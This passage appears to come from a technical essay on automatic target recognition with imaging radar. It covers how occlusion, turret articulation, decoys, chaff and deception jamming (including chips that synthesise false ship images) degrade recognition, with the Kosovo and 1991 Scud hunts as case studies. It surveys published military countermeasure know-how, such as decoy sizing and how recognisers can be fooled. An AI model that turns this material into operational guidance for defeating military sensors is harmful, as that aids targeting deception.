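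That second result depends on the scout car being hidden too. A scout car in full view gets far more accidental votes, and Jones and Bhanu estimated that rejecting it would require a threshold of about 200 votes, while a target with half its points covered gets only about 190. They therefore put the practical limit at about 50% occlusion, well below the 70% in their main result. An opponent could reach that limit by parking where trees cover half the vehicle and uncovered civilian vehicles are nearby.

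The simulation also made recognition easier than it would be in practice. The right vehicle received almost exactly as many votes as it would if every uncovered point had stayed in place. A real vehicle seen on another day, from a slightly different angle, would lose more of its points. A simulation of two tanks side by side tested interference more directly. With an unknown tank about 2 m away, the program still recognised a T-80 at 352 of 360 headings. Most failures occurred where the other tank stood broadside between the T-80 and the radar.

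Turning a vehicle's turret hurt recognition less than the loss of matching pixels would suggest. In their articulation study, Jones and Bhanu matched real images of the T-72 and the ZSU-23/4 with turned turrets against models with the turrets forward. Their program recognised the vehicle in 190 of 192 images and rejected the other two as unknown. It also mistook the BRDM-2 for a T-72 in 32 of 254 images, a false alarm rate of 12.6%. The tests were small. They turned the turrets of only two vehicles, to one new position, and used the same individual vehicles in the models and the test images.

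Combining the two changes reduced recognition further. An earlier version of the program, which used 20 points and ignored their strength, recognised only 70% of simulated vehicles that had turned turrets or raised missiles and had also lost 30% of their points. Bhanu and Lin took a different approach in *Recognition of Occluded Targets Using Stochastic Models*, arranging the scattering centres in a sequence and modelling it with hidden Markov models, which estimate how probable a sequence is for each vehicle. The MSTAR programme's own recogniser used shadows to infer that part of a vehicle was missing when up to 30% of it was hidden.

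### The extended operating conditions

The MSTAR programme included such changes in its tests. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists every heading over a range of depression angles, different squint angles (the angle between the flight path and the radar beam), changes in vehicle articulation and configuration, obscuration by trees or layover, and differences between individual vehicles of one type. Keydel and colleagues illustrated the effect of each with synthetic images and concluded that these conditions can change a signature profoundly. They used this to argue for model-based ATR, which can adjust its predictions to a new situation without retraining.

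Ross and colleagues described the standard experiments for the public data in 1998 (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). The experiments change one condition and keep the others close to the training set. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes two later versions of them. In one, a classifier trained on four vehicle types had to recognise 2,710 images of five individual T-72s that differed in version. One of the five is also listed among the training tanks, which would make that part easier. In the other, the classifier was trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on the same individual vehicles at 30°. Changing one condition at a time shows which one causes a failure, but an opponent can change several at once.

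Also in 1998, Mossing and Ross evaluated how sensitive recognition was to these conditions. Their work included vehicles in revetments, the banked positions that armies dig for protection, but the images were never made public. According to Jones and Bhanu, published tests of template matching and competing methods in that period covered only small amounts of occlusion, typically 25% or less.

The best published figures for accuracy under mixed conditions are in Dougherty's 2005 study. Outside evaluators' data included 12 target types, 15 other vehicles, three depression angles, several backgrounds, obscured vehicles, different versions of each type, open doors and hatches, and turned turrets. The algorithms named the right type for 85% of targets when they detected 90% of them. When a stricter threshold left only the half easiest to detect, they named the right type for up to 95%. The study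 did not publish separate scores for each condition, so we can't tell how much of the loss in accuracy came from hiding and how much from angle or configuration.

Modern networks are also sensitive to viewing angle. They score about 99% on the standard MSTAR test, where the training and test angles are nearly identical. But on a newer set of civilian vehicles, Shaya found average accuracies of 57%, 39% and 26% when the nearest training angle was 15°, 30° and 45° away.

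### Searching thousands of square kilometres

Hiding helps an opponent most when the searcher has a large area to cover, because targets are rare there and false alarms grow with the area. An appendix to Dougherty's study sets out the calculation. A "find" sensor covers $\alpha$ square kilometres an hour and produces $\varphi$ false detections per square kilometre. Something then has to check each one. If the same sensor does both jobs and each check takes $T$ hours, searching an area $A$ takes

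$$t = \frac{A}{\alpha}\,(1 + \alpha\varphi T).$$

The study used 4,000 km² an hour for $\alpha$ and checks of one to five minutes. The table applies the formula to an area of 10,000 km² with 20 targets and one minute per check. The Lincoln Laboratory rows use the results for camouflaged vehicles.

| System and setting | False alarms per km² | Targets reported | False reports | Correct share of reports | Search time |
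|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, first stage only | 30 | 16 | 300,000 | 0.005% | 5,000 hours |
| Lincoln, all three stages | 0.3 | 14 | 3,000 | 0.5% | 53 hours |
| 2005 algorithms, 90% detection | 1 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 169 hours |
| 2005 algorithms, 50% detection | 0.02 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 6 hours |

Without false alarms the search would take two and a half hours. These figures are extrapolated a long way from the Lincoln tests, which used only 5 km² of terrain. They also exclude civilian vehicles, because the rates for the 2005 algorithms count only false alarms from clutter. One target-sized lorry per square kilometre would add 9,000 false reports to the third row.

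A second aircraft could do the checking while the first keeps searching. False detections lie about $1/\sqrt{\varphi}$ km apart on average, so an aircraft that has to fly over each one needs a speed of

$$v = \alpha\sqrt{\varphi}.$$

To keep up with the search, an aircraft that visits every false alarm would have to fly at about 2,200 km/h if there are 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre, and 570 km/h if there are 0.02. An aircraft flying at 200 km/h can keep up only if there is at most one false alarm per 400 km². A sensor that can check from a distance shortens the route, and several aircraft can share it. The model assumes that every check gives the right answer, which is optimistic for a vehicle under trees.

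Between the two 2005 settings, raising detection from 50% to 90% multiplied the false alarms by 50. An opponent who hides vehicles well enough to push them below the strict threshold therefore forces the searcher either to miss them or to check thousands of false reports, and mobile targets can leave before the checks are finished. Dougherty's study estimated that false alarm rates in 1 m radar images were up to 100 times too high to screen everything that one Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, could collect. Commanders had already limited the drone's tasks to what analysts could examine, so the drone used only a small fraction of its capacity.

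### Natural variation and deliberate choice

Almost none of these tests used variations chosen to defeat a recogniser. The testers turned turrets to fixed positions, photographed whichever versions of a tank they had, and deleted scattering centres from each side in turn. The results are averages over these cases. An opponent can look for the worst case, and Jones and Bhanu's results indicate that it can be much worse than the average. Recognition of their simulated T-72 with a turned turret failed mostly at headings where few of its points had stayed in place. Recognition of the simulated M1 failed at about one heading in six, while recognition of the T-80 never failed.

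An opponent who wants to exploit such a weakness has to know roughly where the radar will be, because a heading or a bank that works from one side may fail from another. It also helps to know which vehicles and positions the recogniser's library contains. Both are hard to find out, and a crew often has to point its gun in a particular direction anyway. Parking under trees or beside lorries takes much less knowledge, so those methods are the most likely to carry over from natural variation to deliberate use.

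The Lincoln Laboratory camouflage test comes closest to a direct measurement. Novak and colleagues describe its vehicles as realistically deployed as well as covered with radar nets, so the drop in detection combines the effects of the nets and of where the vehicles stood. Dougherty noted in 2005 that the adversary decides which types and versions of target appear, and how they are deployed, articulated and camouflaged. The study therefore supports the inference that opponents could exploit these weaknesses, but no opponent was involved in producing its test data. Performance can also fall without an opponent. In one programme Dougherty describes, engineers updated the sensor between development and production, and the expensive library of signatures already collected worked less well with the new one.

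## Decoys

A decoy is an object or emission that imitates a real target. It adds false reports to the real ones, so the enemy fires weapons at dummies and its analysts spend time examining them. Flares that draw off heat-seeking missiles and transmitters that create false radar images work the same way.

### How decoys dilute the reports

Suppose an area holds 20 vehicles and 60 decoys, and a recogniser declares 90% of the vehicles and 60% of the decoys to be targets. It reports 18 vehicles and 36 decoys, so one in three declared targets is a real vehicle. If better software halves the share of decoys declared targets to 30%, it reports 18 of each, and one in two is a real vehicle.

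The earlier formula for the share of correct declarations is easier to read here as odds:

$$\frac{\text{real declarations}}{\text{false declarations}} = \frac{N_t}{N_d}\times\frac{P_d}{P_f}$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of decoys and $P_f$ the rate at which the recogniser declares them to be targets, while $N_t$ and $P_d$ still describe the real vehicles. An army can make up for crude decoys by using more of them, since 120 decoys with a $P_f$ of 0.3 produce as many false declarations on average as 60 with a $P_f$ of 0.6. If the decoys match the vehicles in everything the recogniser measures, $P_f$ equals $P_d$ at every threshold. Adjusting the threshold then doesn't change the fraction of declarations that are real, which stays at one in four, the same as the fraction of objects that are real.

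How much decoys hurt the enemy depends on what it is short of. An enemy with plenty of weapons can attack all 54 reported objects and wastes only 36 shots on decoys. An enemy with only 18 weapons, choosing at random among the reports, would hit about 6 vehicles instead of 18. Analysts' time can also run short. At five minutes per report, checking all 54 takes four and a half hours, while checking only the 18 real vehicles would take an hour and a half.

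### Visual, thermal and radar decoys

A decoy only has to match the features that the enemy's sensor measures, at the distance and in the time the enemy has. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) write in *Countermeasures*, a study of missile defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that "replica" decoys must be indistinguishable from the real object to the enemy's sensors, "but not necessarily to the human eye".

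Visual decoys copy a target's size, shape and colour. The unaided eye can separate details about one minute of arc apart, or about 1.3 m for a pilot looking straight down from 15,000 feet. At that distance a dummy tank needs roughly the right outline and shadow, but its wheels and hatches hardly matter. Binoculars that magnify 20 times reduce this to about 7 cm in principle, which makes a crude dummy much easier to recognise as a fake.

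Thermal decoys have to be warm in the right places, and they have to stay warm. A sheet of material approaches the temperature of the air with a time constant of roughly

$$\tau = \frac{\rho\,c\,d}{h},$$

where $\rho$ is its density, $c$ its specific heat, $d$ its thickness and $h$ the rate at which its surface loses heat per degree. With $h$ at 10 watts per square metre per degree, 20 mm of steel takes about two hours and a millimetre of fabric two or three minutes. After sunset an unheated fabric tank therefore cools long before a real one does. A heater can replace the lost warmth, but it must also put the hot spots where the engine and exhaust would be.

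For radar, the simplest decoy is a corner reflector, three flat plates that meet at right angles and imitate the bright corners of a vehicle. If the plates are triangular, with edges of length $a$ along the joins, the greatest radar cross-section is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}.$$

At a wavelength of 3 cm, a reflector with 22 cm edges has a peak radar cross-section of about 11 m², slightly more than that of the vehicle in the earlier clutter calculation. A small metal object can therefore trigger a constant false alarm rate detector as easily as a tank.

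Getting past the later stages is harder. In an image with 0.3 m resolution, a single reflector appears as one very bright point. Lincoln Laboratory's discriminator also measured how an object's brightest points were arranged, and template matching compares the whole pattern. A convincing decoy needs several bright points at about the right spacing, in a pattern that changes with viewing angle as a vehicle's does. It also needs a shadow of the right length. Corner reflectors are therefore cheap decoys against a coarse-resolution radar, but a decoy for a fine-resolution radar has to be closer to a model of the vehicle.

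### Disguising the real object as a decoy

Anti-simulation reverses the usual method by making the real object look like a decoy. The idea became prominent in a dispute over the National Missile Defense system that the United States planned in the 1990s. A ground-based rocket would release a "kill vehicle" to collide with a nuclear warhead in space. Officers on the ground would authorise the launch, but the kill vehicle would choose its target without help in the final hundred seconds, as Washington File's *Pentagon Special Briefing on NMD Technology, Mission* (2000) records. The kill vehicle was therefore an automatic target recogniser, though for warheads rather than tanks.

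Decoys work well in space because, without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Sessler and colleagues started with replicas that copy a warhead's shape, spin, radar echo and infrared emission. Since some small difference might give the replicas away, an attacker could make every decoy slightly different so that the warhead does not stand out. Anti-simulation goes further by putting the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releasing many empty balloons with it. The decoys then only need to resemble the balloon holding the warhead, rather than a bare warhead.

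Disguising a warhead also undermines a common way of saving computation. A defence facing hundreds of objects quickly discards those that look nothing like the expected warhead, much as Lincoln Laboratory's discriminator rejects anything too different from a typical vehicle. The defence may discard a disguised warhead at this stage, particularly if the attacker adds one decoy that looks like a bare warhead.

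In an example from Sessler and colleagues, ten missiles carry a total of two warheads and 500 decoys, and the defence has 250 interceptors. Even if every interceptor destroys the object it aims at, the chance of stopping a given warhead is 250/502, or just under one half. The chance of stopping both is about one quarter, so at least one warhead gets through about three times in four.

Britain had reportedly already built something similar. Its Chevaline system, for missiles on Polaris submarines, enclosed warheads and heavy decoys in balloons and released many empty balloons with them. The study, written by physicists and engineers using only published information, concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures that would defeat the planned system.

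### The defenders' reply

In Senate testimony, Kadish (2000), the general in charge of the programme, acknowledged that decoys are easy to make for this phase of flight but argued that the defence could still tell them from warheads. A short-wavelength X-band radar would examine the objects first, and the kill vehicle would then compare them using its own infrared and visible-light sensors. The system would later add more infrared satellites. The long flight through space would leave time to fire, check the result and fire again. If the system could not tell a sophisticated decoy from a warhead, it would shoot at both.

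Kadish also cited test results. Two kill vehicles had flown past clusters of 11 objects without trying to hit anything, and in another test a radar had observed 22 objects. The first interception attempt involved a warhead, a balloon and the vehicle that had released them. The kill vehicle looked at the balloon first, rejected it, then found and destroyed the warhead. An independent panel led by the retired general Larry Welch judged the design adequate against the simple threat that the Pentagon expected at first, but warned that more advanced decoys would make discrimination harder. Kadish added that the critics lacked classified data, and that countries such as North Korea would have done little testing of their own countermeasures.

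Theodore Postol, a co-author of the 2000 study, disputed the evidence, telling the Arms Control Association that the programme's own infrared data held "essentially no exploitable information" for separating decoys from warheads. Kadish's point about untested countermeasures applies better to replicas than to balloons. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), an attacker might have to flight-test replicas to trust them but could perhaps run unobserved ground tests of balloons that enclose warheads.

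The later tests do not show whether the system could defeat a disguised warhead. The physicists found that the interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) likewise found no realistic decoys in any test up to 2018. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency rejected the physicists' overall conclusion and pointed to a favourable report from the Pentagon's testers and to recent successes.

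The defence has since gained the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which tracked its first live target representing an intercontinental missile in June 2025 (Hair, 2025, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*). The U.S. Space Force announced the radar's entry into service that December in *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025). It uses a longer wavelength than an X-band radar and so resolves less detail. Lamb and Grego, who led the physicists' study, still maintained in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that nobody had demonstrated an interception under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

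Both sides agree that the defence must tell warheads from decoys, but they disagree about whether its sensors can measure some property that the balloon does not hide. The critics rely on an analysis of the physics, not on flight tests of such balloons against this system. The published successes involved decoys that differed from the warhead in known ways, so they are weak evidence that the system could identify a warhead disguised to remove those differences.

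### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that Yugoslav forces had 350 tanks there. The forces hid their tanks among trees and buildings and set out dummies. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) and *Nato dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers* (Evans, 1999) described the deception just after the war.

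In Kosovo, mostly aircrews and analysts identified the targets, so the case is evidence about human recognition and only indirectly about software. Haun, who flew 28 missions there in an A-10 attack aircraft, reports in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that he searched by eye and with 20-power binoculars, usually from above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. He saw more and more decoys as the war went on.

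Four sets of figures for Yugoslav losses appeared within a year:

| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Early estimate |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Losses it admitted |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Strikes confirmed by a further source |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks found on the ground |

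Part of the gap comes from what was counted as a tank. The Pentagon and NATO included self-propelled guns because they look like tanks from the air. NATO's count of 93 tanks consisted of 26 destroyed outright and 67 damaged. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, and that *Newsweek* reported only the 14. The remaining disagreement is about the 67 vehicles that left no wreck.

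NATO's assessors began with 1,955 pilots' reports and accepted a strike if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, satellite images or an inspection on the ground. John Barry of *Newsweek* objected, in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), that 55% of the accepted strikes had only one such source. He wrote that in just over 40% of those, the source was a satellite's record of a flash, which showed that a bomb had gone off but seldom what it had hit. If he was right, a flash was the only support for the pilot's report in more than a fifth of all accepted strikes. Stephen Aubin, replying for the magazine, said that the single sources were strong enough to remove all doubt.

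They also disagreed about why there were so few wrecks. Inspectors reached the sites in July, up to three months after the strikes, and NATO said that Yugoslav crews had towed damaged vehicles away. *True Blue* (2000), an article in Air Force Magazine, which is published by an association that promotes air power, says that Yugoslavia used about a hundred heavy transporters in its withdrawal. But the inspectors found no drag marks, and *Disjointed War*, a study by the research institute RAND, says that Yugoslavia had few such transporters. RAND thought it unlikely that many more vehicles had been destroyed than the wrecks showed, though some may have had damage that crews could repair on the spot.

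Arms control declarations do not settle how many tanks Yugoslavia lost. It declared 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 a year later, nine fewer. Yet NATO's inspectors had found 14 wrecked tanks, so either the declarations left out some losses or some of the wrecks were derelicts already removed from the inventory.

The number of bombs dropped on decoys is even less certain. NATO identified 25 strikes on decoys among the 1,102 it accepted, about 2%. That is a minimum, because an unknown number of the roughly 850 reports that assessors could not confirm may also have been strikes on decoys. The popular account of Kosovo as a success for dummy tanks therefore goes beyond the evidence. *Disjointed War* attributes the low losses mainly to cloud (only 21 of the 78 days had good weather), rugged terrain, dispersal, slow targeting and rules that required pilots to identify targets positively.

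One of Haun's own strikes shows that real positions, like dummies, can mislead. He bombed a barn after seeing tank tracks leading into it from freshly dug earth banks. When he returned in 2010, the owners confirmed that Yugoslav tanks had used the barn but told him the tanks had left the day before the strike. The bombs destroyed the family's tractor and car and killed 60 sheep.

### Missile launchers in Iraq, 1991

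During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia for more than a month, while coalition aircraft searched the desert for the mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war and Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen summarised in 1993, found no indisputable proof that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any.

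The survey concluded that most of the objects hit, and perhaps all, were decoys, tanker trucks or other things whose infrared and radar signatures resembled a launcher's. Aircrews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to attack in only eight cases. The survey could not determine how many of the 80 claims were decoys and how many were ordinary lorries. As in Kosovo, the evidence shows how far claims exceeded proof, but not how much decoys contributed to the gap.

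### What decoys cost and when they fail

A decoy pays for itself if it costs less than the weapons it attracts. If the enemy fires one missile at each declared target, a decoy that is declared a target with probability $P_f$ draws $P_f$ missiles on average. Against a $100,000 missile, a decoy with a $P_f$ of 0.6 breaks even at $60,000, without counting any vehicles it saves. The attacker can still gain by firing at every declared target, decoys included. If one declared target in three is real and the attacker values a tank at $3 million, each $100,000 missile does an expected $1 million of damage. Haun defended strikes on dummies in Kosovo on these grounds, since targets were rare and bombs plentiful. He thought decoys might matter more in wars where costly precision weapons run short, as they have in Ukraine.

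The imbalance is greatest in missile defence. The American Physical Society estimates that the existing interceptors cost about $70 million each and expects the defence to fire four or five at every object it cannot identify. The 44 interceptors would then cover 9 to 11 objects, at $280 million or more per object, while a decoy may weigh only a few kilograms.

Decoys become less effective when the enemy can also observe them with a different sensor or from a different angle. Suppose a second sensor checks the 54 reports from the opening example and accepts 90% of the vehicles and 20% of the decoys, and its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. About 16 vehicles and 7 decoys remain, and the share of real targets rises from 33% to 69%. Another image from the same sensor and direction may add almost nothing, because a dummy that passed once will probably pass again. A radar image from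 a new angle is more useful, because the dummy's bright points must then match a different pattern.

Movement can also distinguish a real vehicle from a dummy, but not when the real vehicle is parked. Haun destroyed a self-propelled gun in a moving convoy after a drone had spotted armoured vehicles nearby, but it was the only moving vehicle he attacked in the war. Yugoslav forces later drove at night, under cloud or in civilian cars.

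For missiles, the test that a light decoy fails is air resistance. An object's deceleration in the atmosphere is inversely proportional to its ballistic coefficient,

$$\beta = \frac{W}{C_D A},$$

where $W$ is its weight, $C_D$ its drag coefficient and $A$ its cross-sectional area. If two balloons have the same shape and size but one weighs 5 kg and the other holds a warhead and weighs 1,000 kg, the empty one slows 200 times as sharply at the same speed and height. This separation may come too late, because the planned kill vehicle could not intercept below about 130 km. Chevaline's decoys reportedly carried small thrusters to make up for the drag.

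Every extra check also takes time. Haun found that in Kosovo, reports more than six hours old seldom led to a successful strike, so a dummy that holds the enemy's attention for an afternoon can protect a real vehicle even if an analyst later identifies the dummy.

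## Jamming and false radar images

The cruder form of jamming fills a radar receiver with noise until real targets disappear. Jamming can also deceive, using a transmitter to put a false target into the radar image at a spot where the ground is empty. Unlike a physical decoy, the false target gives a second sensor no object to examine.

Noise jamming degrades the sensor's data and lowers the chance of detecting a real target, $P_d$, but it is easy to notice. It appears on a search radar's display as a bright line in the direction of the jammer, and an analyst with a spoiled image knows to look again. Deception jamming adds false objects to an image that still looks normal, so false reports dilute the real ones, as they do with dummy tanks. RF Cafe's *Jamming-to-Signal Ratio (J/S)*, a page from an electronic warfare handbook, proposes "forgery" as a better word for deception.

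### Noise against an imaging radar

Whether noise hides a target depends first on how strongly it reaches the receiver compared with the echo. For a jammer that the target itself carries, the ratio is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j\,G_j\,4\pi R^2}{P_t\,G_t\,\sigma},$$

where $P_j$ and $G_j$ are the jammer's power and antenna gain, $P_t$ and $G_t$ are the radar's, $\sigma$ is the target's radar cross-section and $R$ is the distance. The ratio grows with distance because the jammer's signal travels one way and the echo travels both ways. In the handbook's example, an aircraft 31 km from a radar achieves a ratio of 6.25 dB. At half that distance the ratio is close to 0 dB, meaning that the echo is as strong as the jamming. Engineers call the distance at which the echo emerges the burn-through range.

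This ratio describes the signal as it arrives, before the imaging radar processes it. The radar sends long pulses, called chirps, whose frequency rises or falls, and compares each echo with a copy of the pulse it sent. This comparison gathers the energy of the whole echo at one instant. The number of independent samples it adds together is roughly the pulse's duration times its bandwidth, called the time-bandwidth product. The radar then adds the results from many pulses along its flight path, correcting the phase of each for the changing distance.

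When $N$ samples of an echo line up, their amplitude grows $N$ times and their power $N^2$ times. Samples of random noise have unrelated phases, so their total power grows only $N$ times. The echo therefore gains on the noise by a factor of $N$, the processing gain. For an illustrative radar with a time-bandwidth product of 10,000 that combines 1,000 pulses,

$$N = 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10^7,$$

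or 70 dB. Noise that arrives 50 dB stronger than the echo of a small target is still 20 dB weaker than that echo in the finished image. These figures are realistic. The satellite radar that Zefi, Ilioudis and colleagues (2024) simulated in *A deceptive jamming technique against bistatic SAR* has a time-bandwidth product of 3,000 and combines 1,500 pulses, for a gain of about 67 dB.

Noise jamming can still work, particularly against satellites, because the jammer's signal travels only one way while the radar's must travel out and back, an advantage that is greatest at long range. Condley (1991), in *Some system considerations for electronic countermeasures to synthetic aperture radar*, an analysis for Britain's Admiralty Research Establishment, examined simple noise jamming of a typical space-based SAR and concluded that this vulnerability would tend to cancel the radar's promise for watching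 ships.

Noise jamming defeats the recogniser at its first stage, detection. The vehicle in the earlier clutter calculation was 17.6 times as bright as the average ground cell and scored 4.1, above the CFAR threshold of 3.5. If jamming adds ten times the ground's brightness to every cell, the vehicle's cells rise from 17.6 to 27.6 and the background rises from 1 to 11. The ratio falls to 2.5, or 4 dB, and with the same 3 dB spread the score drops to 1.3. The detector keeps its false alarm rate steady but misses the vehicle. According to a US Navy textbook chapter on countermeasures, such a detector has no immunity to jamming, and under severe jamming it can have the same effect as switching the receiver off.

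Most of the publicly documented noise in real SAR images is accidental. In *Spaceborne synthetic aperture radar and noise jamming* (1997), Dumper, Cooper and colleagues pointed to interference from land-based radars in early images from the Japanese satellite JERS. Klumpp, Bachmann and colleagues report in *Analysis and Mitigation of RF Interferences in X-band SAR Data* that airports, harbours, air surveillance radars and other satellites increasingly affect images from the German satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. These cases confirm that stray transmitters can damage images, but they don't measure how many vehicles a recogniser would fail to recognise as a result.

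### Returning the radar's own pulse

A copy of the radar's pulse sent back by a device also gets the processing gain, because the receiver lines up the copy's samples as it would an echo's. If the copy's phase also changes from pulse to pulse as a real object's echo would, the false target gets the full 70 dB. The copy then only has to be as strong as a real echo when it reaches the radar, while random noise would need ten million times as much power to look equally bright in the image.

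| Signal reaching the illustrative radar | Gain within each pulse | Gain across pulses | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | None | Brighter background everywhere |
| Copy with the wrong phase from pulse to pulse | 40 dB | Little or none | Smeared bright patches |
| Copy with the phase corrected for a chosen spot | 40 dB | 30 dB | Sharp false target |

In *Categorization of Jammers for Spaceborne SAR Systems* (2026), Chiari, Jagdhuber and colleagues simulated signals of each kind against a satellite radar. The scene contained three very bright point targets and no background. Repeated chirps that only roughly resembled the radar's raised the noise by about 4 dB more than random noise of the same bandwidth, with a hundredth of the power. Unaltered copies of the pulse hid one of the three targets under smeared patches with one five-thousandth of the power. With the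 phase and timing corrected, the simulated jammer produced two false targets as sharply focused as the real ones. The scene was only 50 m across, so the power ratios are a rough guide.

Older jammers could not exploit the gain. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, trace the change to the 1970s, when radars began to rely on coherent processing and the repeaters of the time could imitate an echo's timing but not its phase. Digital radio frequency memory, which appeared in the 1990s, restored the jammer's position. The device converts an incoming pulse to digital samples, stores them, alters them and transmits the result. A delay makes the false target appear farther away, by 150 m for each microsecond. A frequency shift imitates motion towards or away from the radar. The received signal is then a sum,

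$$r(t) = \sum_i A_i\,s(t-\tau_i)\,e^{j(2\pi f_i t+\phi_i)} + \eta(t),$$

where $s$ is the transmitted pulse and $\eta$ is noise. Each object $i$ has its own strength $A_i$, delay $\tau_i$, frequency shift $f_i$ and phase $\phi_i$. One term in the sum is the real echo and the others are forgeries, and all have the same mathematical form.

The classic use is against a radar that tracks one aircraft. The jammer first returns a strong copy of the radar's pulse with no delay, so the tracker locks onto the copy. The jammer then gradually increases the delay, and the tracker follows the copy away from the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the radar has lost its target and has to search again.

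### Chaff and false ships

Chaff is a much simpler way to make false echoes. An aircraft or rocket scatters a cloud of thin metal strips, cut to resonate at the radar's frequency. According to the Navy textbook, a tenth of a pound is enough to imitate a large bomber. A few aircraft can lay a curtain of chaff that hides the aircraft behind them and takes hours to fall.

Engineers learned to build radars that reject chaff by its speed. The strips lose their forward motion almost at once and drift with the wind. An object moving towards a radar at speed $v$ shifts the echo's frequency by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an aircraft approaching at 200 m/s shifts it by about 13,000 Hz, and chaff blown towards the radar at 10 m/s shifts it by about 670 Hz. A radar that filters out slow objects can therefore follow the aircraft through the chaff. This fails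 when the aircraft flies across the beam, because its speed towards the radar is then close to zero.

A ship moving at 10 m/s produces the same Doppler shift as chaff drifting at that speed, so a Doppler filter can't separate them. This is why chaff remained useful at sea. If a chaff cloud blooms close to the ship, a missile that homes on the centre of the combined echo may steer into the cloud and miss the ship.

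An imaging radar can tell them apart by shape. Inverse SAR gets its detail from the target's own motion, such as a ship rocking on the waves. The top of a mast swings faster than the deck, so its echo has a larger frequency shift, and plotting frequency against distance gives a picture of the ship. *Digital Image Synthesizers*, by Pace, Fouts and Zulaica, reproduces such a picture of the USS Crockett with both masts visible. They considered chaff and low-reflection materials mostly ineffective at hiding a large ship from such a radar, and their group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California set out to forge the whole picture.

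The design treats a ship as a row of strips, each at a slightly different distance from the radar. For each strip, the device delays the stored pulse, sets its strength and shifts its phase from one pulse to the next at the rate the ship's rocking would cause. It then transmits the sum of these signals. The values come from a Naval Research Laboratory program that predicts the radar signatures of ships. Model-based ATR relies on the same kind of prediction, so a more accurate signature model can improve both the recogniser and the false image.

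Pace, Fouts and colleagues (2002) published the design in *Digital false-target image synthesiser for countering ISAR*. In his thesis, *Performance analysis of a digital image synthesizer as a counter-measure*, Le Dantec (2002) modelled the circuit and the radar's processing to see what the radar would display. He found that the design tolerated substantial rounding errors. In *A single-chip false target radar image generator for countering wideband imaging radars*, Fouts, Pace and colleagues (2003) reported building and testing a chip with 81,632 transistors that could generate false images of targets as large as an aircraft carrier.

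A later chip had 5.5 million transistors and could handle 512 strips. When Pace, Fouts and Zulaica described it, the group had manufactured the chip but still had to test it and connect it to a radio frequency memory. They used a MATLAB simulation to produce an image of a false ship from 32 strips. They judged that it closely matched the Crockett's image, but did not measure how often an operator or a program would accept it. The work therefore shows that the circuit could be built and that the mathematics produces a ship-like image, but not that the chip could deceive a working radar at sea.

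The group later added sea clutter to the false image to make it more resistant to the radar's protective measures (Lin 2012, *Generation of Clutter within a Structured Target Synthesizer*).

### Why people and algorithms accept the same image

A forged echo enters the radar data before the image is formed. A human analyst and a template matcher both work from the finished image and don't see the signal behind it. If the false ship has the right length, masts and superstructure, the analyst has the same reasons as the program to call it a ship. The attacker has to know the radar well, but may need to know nothing about the recogniser except the kind of target it looks for.

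People do have an advantage when the real echo stays in view. An operator watching a tracking radar's display can see the strong copy slide away from the aircraft and keep following the aircraft by hand. The Navy textbook recommends this, although manual tracking is less smooth and makes weapons miss by more. It also notes that an automatic processor can handle only the jamming its designers anticipated. Automatic circuits do better against noise from a few directions, because they adjust the threshold faster than an operator can.

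A false target in a still image shows the operator no such movement. A program that works on the raw signal may do better than a person, since it can check properties that the image does not display. For example, digital memories round off the phase of the pulses they store, which leaves faint traces in the spectrum that some detectors look for. Researchers have also trained neural networks to identify the type of jamming from the signal. According to Calatrava and colleagues, these networks need large amounts of training data and tend to overfit the simulated environment.

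### How radars expose a copied pulse

The most direct remedy is to keep changing the pulse so that a jammer's stored copies no longer match. *SAR-ECCM using phase-perturbed LFM chirp signals and DRFM repeat jammer penalization* (2006) proposed altering the chirp at every position along the flight path in a way known only to the radar's user, so a jammer that replays the previous pulse sends the wrong one. If the 1,000 pulses in the illustrative radar have random starting phases, late copies no longer add up in step and lose the 30 dB gain across pulses. If the pattern inside each pulse changes as well, the copies can also lose most of the 40 dB gain within the pulse, which leaves them little better than noise.

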